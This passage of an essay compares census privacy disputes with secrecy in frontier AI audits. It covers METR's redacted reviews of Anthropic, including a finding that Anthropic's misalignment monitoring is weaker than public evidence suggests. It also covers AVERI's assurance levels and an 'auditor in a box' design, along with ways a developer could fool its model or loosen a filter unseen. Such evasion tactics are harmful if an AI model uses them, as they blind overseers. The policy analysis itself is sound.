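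Their change of sides need not be inconsistent, because the alternative to noisy tables had changed. In 2020, the alternative was equally detailed tables that appeared exact, while in 2026 it was coarser tables or none. A demographer can dislike noisy tables and still prefer them to the 2026 alternatives.

Critics also began directing the complaint about authority at the department. At the August conference, the Bureau's leaders said that the balance between detail, accuracy and confidentiality is a policy question, much as Abowd and Schmutte had argued in 2019. At least three people in the audience accepted that the department could put accuracy first but objected to its choosing the statistical method. The distinction is sound, because an official can reasonably decide how much error the public should tolerate, but finding the method that causes the least error for a given level of protection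 takes technical work.

The Bureau had chosen differential privacy on its own, and many users felt it had not listened to them. But it then published test files for two years and changed its settings in response to complaints. The department published no test data before its ban. Dwork and the other signers of the protest say the department bypassed legally required procedures. Jarosz and colleagues are more cautious. They note that internal orders of this kind don't normally need a public comment period, though many people in the audience thought this was an inadequate way to make such a large change.

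In an August letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the department which experts it had consulted and how many data series it expected to lose. She requested answers by August 20 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

Secrecy also drew new complaints. In June, Dwork and the other signers reported that government pages explaining noise infusion were going offline and that the department had removed a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper.

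### Delays, and the plans for 2030

On August 4, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no release date for the 2025 American Community Survey estimates because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. The survey had never used differential privacy, but the ban also covers older kinds of noise, which had attracted much less controversy.

The delay was shorter than many users had feared. In October, the Census Bureau (2026) set the release for October 29, roughly six weeks later than in recent years. The main tables cover areas with at least 65,000 people, and a simpler set covers areas with at least 20,000, the same thresholds as before. Any one person is hard to pick out in populations this large, so tables for smaller areas would be a harder test of the new rules.

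Estimates for small towns and neighbourhoods come from a separate file that combines five years of answers. According to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Targets January 2027 for 2021-2025 ACS 5-Year Estimates* (2026), the Bureau said on December 4 that it was working towards a January release but gave no reason for the timing. Only one of the five years in this file falls under the new rules, so any loss of detail may appear gradually.

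The table combines the details that Jarosz and colleagues reported with those in the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*.

| Product | Effect of the order |
| --- | --- |
| American Community Survey, five-year estimates | Noise phased out; the first file without any will cover 2025 to 2029 |
| 2030 census | Privacy protections redesigned; demonstration data due in mid-2027 |
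| County Business Patterns (local figures on employers) | Bureau looking for alternatives to noise |
| Data linking workers and employers | Noise continues for now, because agreements with 12 states require it |
| Main economic indicators | Little change, since most already rely on suppression |
| Local estimates of income and poverty | No change expected |

The last row supports boyd and Sarathy's account. The Bureau's leaders expected no change to the poverty estimates because people had always understood them to be imprecise. Steed and colleagues found that errors in estimates of this kind misdirected about $1 billion. The department was less troubled by these known errors than by the smaller errors in counts that people believed to be exact.

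The Bureau plans to include a simulated version of its unprotected census file in the 2027 demonstration data, so that outsiders can measure both the accuracy and the privacy protection of the proposed tables. This could remedy a complaint from the earlier dispute, when outsiders could compare the test files only with 2010 figures that the Bureau had already altered.

By then, some of the data that civil-rights groups wanted to protect may no longer exist. In September 2026, the administration proposed removing the questions on race and ethnicity from the 2030 census and excluding noncitizens without green cards from the count, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked planning documents used the ban on noise to justify dropping the questions, a justification they consider a pretext. The argument has some logic,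 since a combination of race, age and block can easily identify people and the Bureau has lost its main way of hiding them, but the department itself created that problem when it banned noise three months earlier.

*Counted* (Hardy, 2026) reports that public comment on the changes to the census was due to close on October 13. As NPR notes, a later administration could revoke the order before 2030. But the Bureau would then have to return to a system it had stopped preparing.

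## What developers and auditors have agreed to, and on what terms

AI developers and auditors have mostly relied on trusted people instead of enclaves or cryptography. They use private contracts to settle questions similar to those about lost accuracy, which census users fought over in open letters and lawsuits.

### Contracts, clean teams and supervised rooms

Most arrangements start with a non-disclosure agreement, which lets a developer sue an auditor who leaks its secrets. A lawsuit can't make the leaked information secret again, so *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests adding professional penalties and some practices from company takeovers. A company that wants to buy a rival may need to see the rival's prices, and its managers would still know them if the sale fell through. To prevent this, the two companies can keep the sensitive files in a clean room, which is a separate place or computer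 system. They admit only a clean team, whose members take no part in decisions that the files could improperly influence.

In the biology audit, two of the institute's staff were allowed to read the developer's training records at its offices and share only their conclusions with colleagues. The developer could also divide the work so that no auditor sees the whole system. Charnock and colleagues list smaller measures from other industries, including escorts, personnel screening and temporary accounts that expire automatically.

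These measures protect the developer's secrets but not the institute's questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving auditors monitored company devices, which is hard to reconcile with its own requirement that developers not be able to observe the tests.

### What METR read and the public did not

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests leading AI models, has published the terms of several of its reviews for Anthropic. One of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling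 out misalignment".

The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Without METR, the public would probably have overestimated how well the monitoring worked. Readers now know that the hidden examples count against it, but not what happened in them. They can't judge whether the reviewers gave the examples the right weight, and other developers can't check their own monitoring for the same weakness.

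Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, but they worked only from Anthropic's own report. A company's right to veto reviews makes the public record harder to interpret, because readers may never hear of the ones it blocked.

The terms changed when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the six evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

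Deeper access also gives a developer more to redact. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had good reason to want to see it themselves.

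The public version of a report can mislead without being false. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

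In November, the chair of the UK House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it could not give the committee the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify, and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

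In September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but in Cotra's view they shouldn't also have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence would let companies copy safety methods that work, and it would help outsiders tell a good evaluator from one that is too friendly. Cotra has worked on METR's own investigations. The November assessment publishes far less evidence than Cotra's standard calls for.

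Redactions do not always keep this much from readers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public.

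### AVERI's assurance levels

These reviews ranged from reading one report to spending weeks inside the company, so readers need a way to judge how reliable each one is. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author works at AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. These are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an auditor may use. The costs and dates below are rough estimates from January 2026.

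| Level | Typical audit | New tools | Cost | Feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box queries and some internal information | None | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, staff interviews | Statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the one in use | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
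| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models | Cryptographic records of training and computing; automated monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams and unannounced inspections | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, formally verified software | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

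Higher assurance levels require more demanding tools because the auditor relies less on the company's honesty. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they can find carelessness but probably not sustained deception. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a company that is trying hard to cheat, and it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Interviews and documents are not enough at that level because a dishonest company can prepare both, and attestation alone is not enough because researchers have forged it cheaply. The AAL-4 plan also has auditors take apart sample chips to look for tampering.

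Secrecy is a separate reason to use such tools at any level. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a secure test environment whenever auditors need access to sensitive material. The biology institute might want an enclave even for an AAL-1 audit, just to keep its questions secret.

An enclave does not raise the assurance level by itself. The Gemini pilot used hardware attestation, but the auditors saw only one model's replies, so the pilot could support an AAL-1 conclusion at most. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research came closer to AAL-2 because it drew on interviews and internal data, although it addressed only one question.

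### "Appropriate" access in the EU

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues report that "appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", and that the code does not specify what these phrases require in practice. The flexible wording allows the standard to rise as techniques improve, but a developer can also use it to argue that limited access is best practice because nobody offers more.

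Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. Article 92 of the Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can do this when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. Article 101 lets it fine a company that fails to provide access. Under the Act's original timetable, both articles applied from August 2, 2026.

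Unlike METR, the Commission does not need the developer's permission. It might still want an enclave to keep its test questions secret from the developer.

### What an audit can lose

In the census, the loss was mostly error in published counts. An AI audit can involve other kinds of loss, and people have accepted each kind in very different circumstances.

| Loss | Example | Who accepted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
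| Noise in a result | LinkedIn added noise to statistics on its recommendations | Researchers in the Christchurch Call pilot |
| A changed model | The test or proof covers a compressed or rounded copy | Research teams, in tests of their own systems |
| Fewer permitted questions | Dailymotion's staff could refuse any query | Researchers in the Christchurch Call pilot |
| Code that nobody outside may inspect | Some of Gemini's code stayed hidden and unchecked | AVERI |
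| Evidence that readers may not see | Anthropic redacted METR's assessment | METR |

AVERI's consent is the clearest on record, but Trask and colleagues don't say why it agreed or whether Singapore's institute agreed to the same thing.

Accepting the uninspected code was reasonable for this pilot. If the prompts had leaked, AVERI and its partners would have lost part of a benchmark, which they could replace at some cost. The enclave also made an accidental leak much less likely. But on AVERI's own scale, this kind of trust in a developer belongs at the lower levels. The same uninspected code would be unacceptable in an AAL-4 audit, where auditors must assume that the company may be cheating.

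### Three lessons from the census

The census dispute suggests that anyone who makes data or a model less accurate should publish how much accuracy was lost. Users could not measure the errors from record swapping because the Census Bureau kept the details secret, whereas researchers could correct their estimates from Facebook's data because the noise was known. A developer that rounds a model can publish the difference in scores between the original and the rounded copy.

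Readers also need to compare the loss with the score's sampling error. If the biology institute asks 300 questions and the model gets 20% right, the choice of questions alone gives the score a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. A loss of 1.6 points, the largest that Sable's copies showed on MMLU, would therefore matter little for a total score.

Hidden code and redactions have no natural unit of measurement. The Google pilot's report discloses that some code went unchecked, but not how much or what that code did. METR's table of evidence is a better model because it at least shows what kinds of material are missing. The census suggests that even a precise figure won't settle an argument until outsiders can test the system themselves.

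It also helps to let users try a method before they depend on it. The Bureau raised its budget after complaints about its test files, whereas the Commerce Department published no test data before its ban. AI auditors have had trial runs too. The 2024 pilot was too small to show how hard a real audit would be, but Pour Demain's trial revealed a slowdown that a test of ordinary replies would have missed.

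The lesson about who decides is the hardest to apply. Some critics of the ban on noise would have let officials decide how much error to tolerate and experts choose the method. In an AI audit, the developer usually has the final say on both. Anthropic decided what to redact from METR's assessment and later decided to withhold the redacted material from Parliament.

A law or regulator could instead set what outsiders must be able to check, and let the developer and auditor choose between a clean team, an enclave and a proof. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted report. But clear authority does not guarantee a good decision, as the ban on noise shows.

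### Where the comparison fails

The Census Bureau was protecting other people's answers and had little to gain from making a particular block look larger or smaller, but an AI developer is protecting its own secrets and is also the party under audit. If it can choose which evidence to withhold, it can withhold whatever looks worst. Auditors can reduce the effect of random noise, which favours neither side, by collecting more data, but a larger sample won't correct for redactions that favour the developer.

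Most privacy techniques for AI audits also add no noise, so developers and auditors have no equivalent of epsilon to adjust. They have to negotiate specific terms, such as which layer the auditor may read or which code stays hidden. Unlike a small town, which had to use the census it was given, an auditor can refuse bad terms and say so publicly.

Readers of an audit are more like users of the census, because they had no part in the negotiations and may see only the published result.

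### An auditor in a box

One proposal, "auditor in a box", would let a language model read the secret material in place of a person. The developer and auditor write a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the analysis and the outputs each side will receive. A step can be ordinary code or a prompt for the model. Both sides sign the plan and send their encrypted data to an enclave running a model with public weights. The enclave follows the plan and releases only the agreed outputs, which could be a single yes or no.

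The proposal still needs human auditors. For example, a METR employee working inside a company might decide that it matters whether the company trains its models on their own written reasoning. The employee could turn this question into a plan that produces a yes-or-no answer each week, then return occasionally to check that the plan still covers the real training system and to look for new questions.

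The model will sometimes raise a false alarm. The developer can then send more evidence to the enclave, which assesses it under rules that both sides have signed. A public log records every appeal, so it would show if a developer kept trying small changes until one worked.

Deliberate deception is harder to prevent. Because the model is public, a developer can experiment on its own copy until it finds a text that reliably fools it. A secret model would be harder to fool, but one side would have to trust the other's model, which could leak information through its answers. It might, for instance, raise a false alarm whenever the developer uses a certain training technique. One proposal is to have five models from auditors in five countries vote on each answer, so that at least three would have to collude. Voting wouldn't help if the developer supplied doctored records, so letting the box query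 the data centre directly might be better.

The designers have published a prototype that runs example plans in a real enclave, but they were still looking for people to use it on their own problems. It seems best suited to narrow factual checks. For example, the UK committee could use it to check whether any redacted passage contradicts METR's published conclusions, but the committee would get a second verdict without seeing any evidence.

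### False assurance, surveillance and the cost of people

A verified result can make a narrow test look more important than it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls an audit an "abstraction error" if it is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. A developer may have research models, customised versions and internal tools that no auditor has tested. It can also loosen a safety filter without changing the weights, so their hash would still match even though the product had become more dangerous. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" safety is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to check.

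This is a strong argument against treating a verified score as proof that a company is safe, but a weaker one against the tools, because some useful claims are precise enough to check, such as a model's score on a fixed set of biology questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state their assumptions and that a finding expire when those assumptions no longer hold. A certificate for the biology audit should therefore name the model version, filters and settings tested, and expire when the developer changes them.

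Tools built for audits could also be used for surveillance. A program that searches users' conversations for plans to make bioweapons could search for political opinions if someone rewrote a sentence of its instructions. One suggested use of the auditor in a box is to store customers' conversations encrypted so that only an approved program can read them. The designers acknowledge that this would no longer be zero data retention and that poor security could expose the conversations.

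They reply that customers can't currently see what a company's monitoring looks for, and that attestation would let them check its exact instructions. That is a real improvement for a customer who has to sign the plan, but it does little for users if only a developer and a government sign. Deleting the conversations is safer for users, and the biology audit doesn't need those conversations.

Relying on trusted people may also take less work than using this technology. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly 140 person-days. NCC Group's partial review of Private AI Compute took 100 person-days and didn't test what any model could do. METR's staff also held about fifteen interviews, and an interviewer, unlike a program agreed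 in advance, can follow up on a surprising answer.

But human auditors may not be independent of the companies they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, which addresses one conflict of interest but not the social ties or Anthropic's ability to revoke access.

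Attackers may also target auditors who hold secrets. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that it considered near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. With an enclave, the auditor does not need to hold the developer's weights.

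The cost comparison also depends on how often the auditor repeats the work. An institute that asks every new model the same secret questions could reuse a reviewed enclave program many times, but an auditor trying to find out why a company's research has sped up needs people who can look around the company and ask questions.
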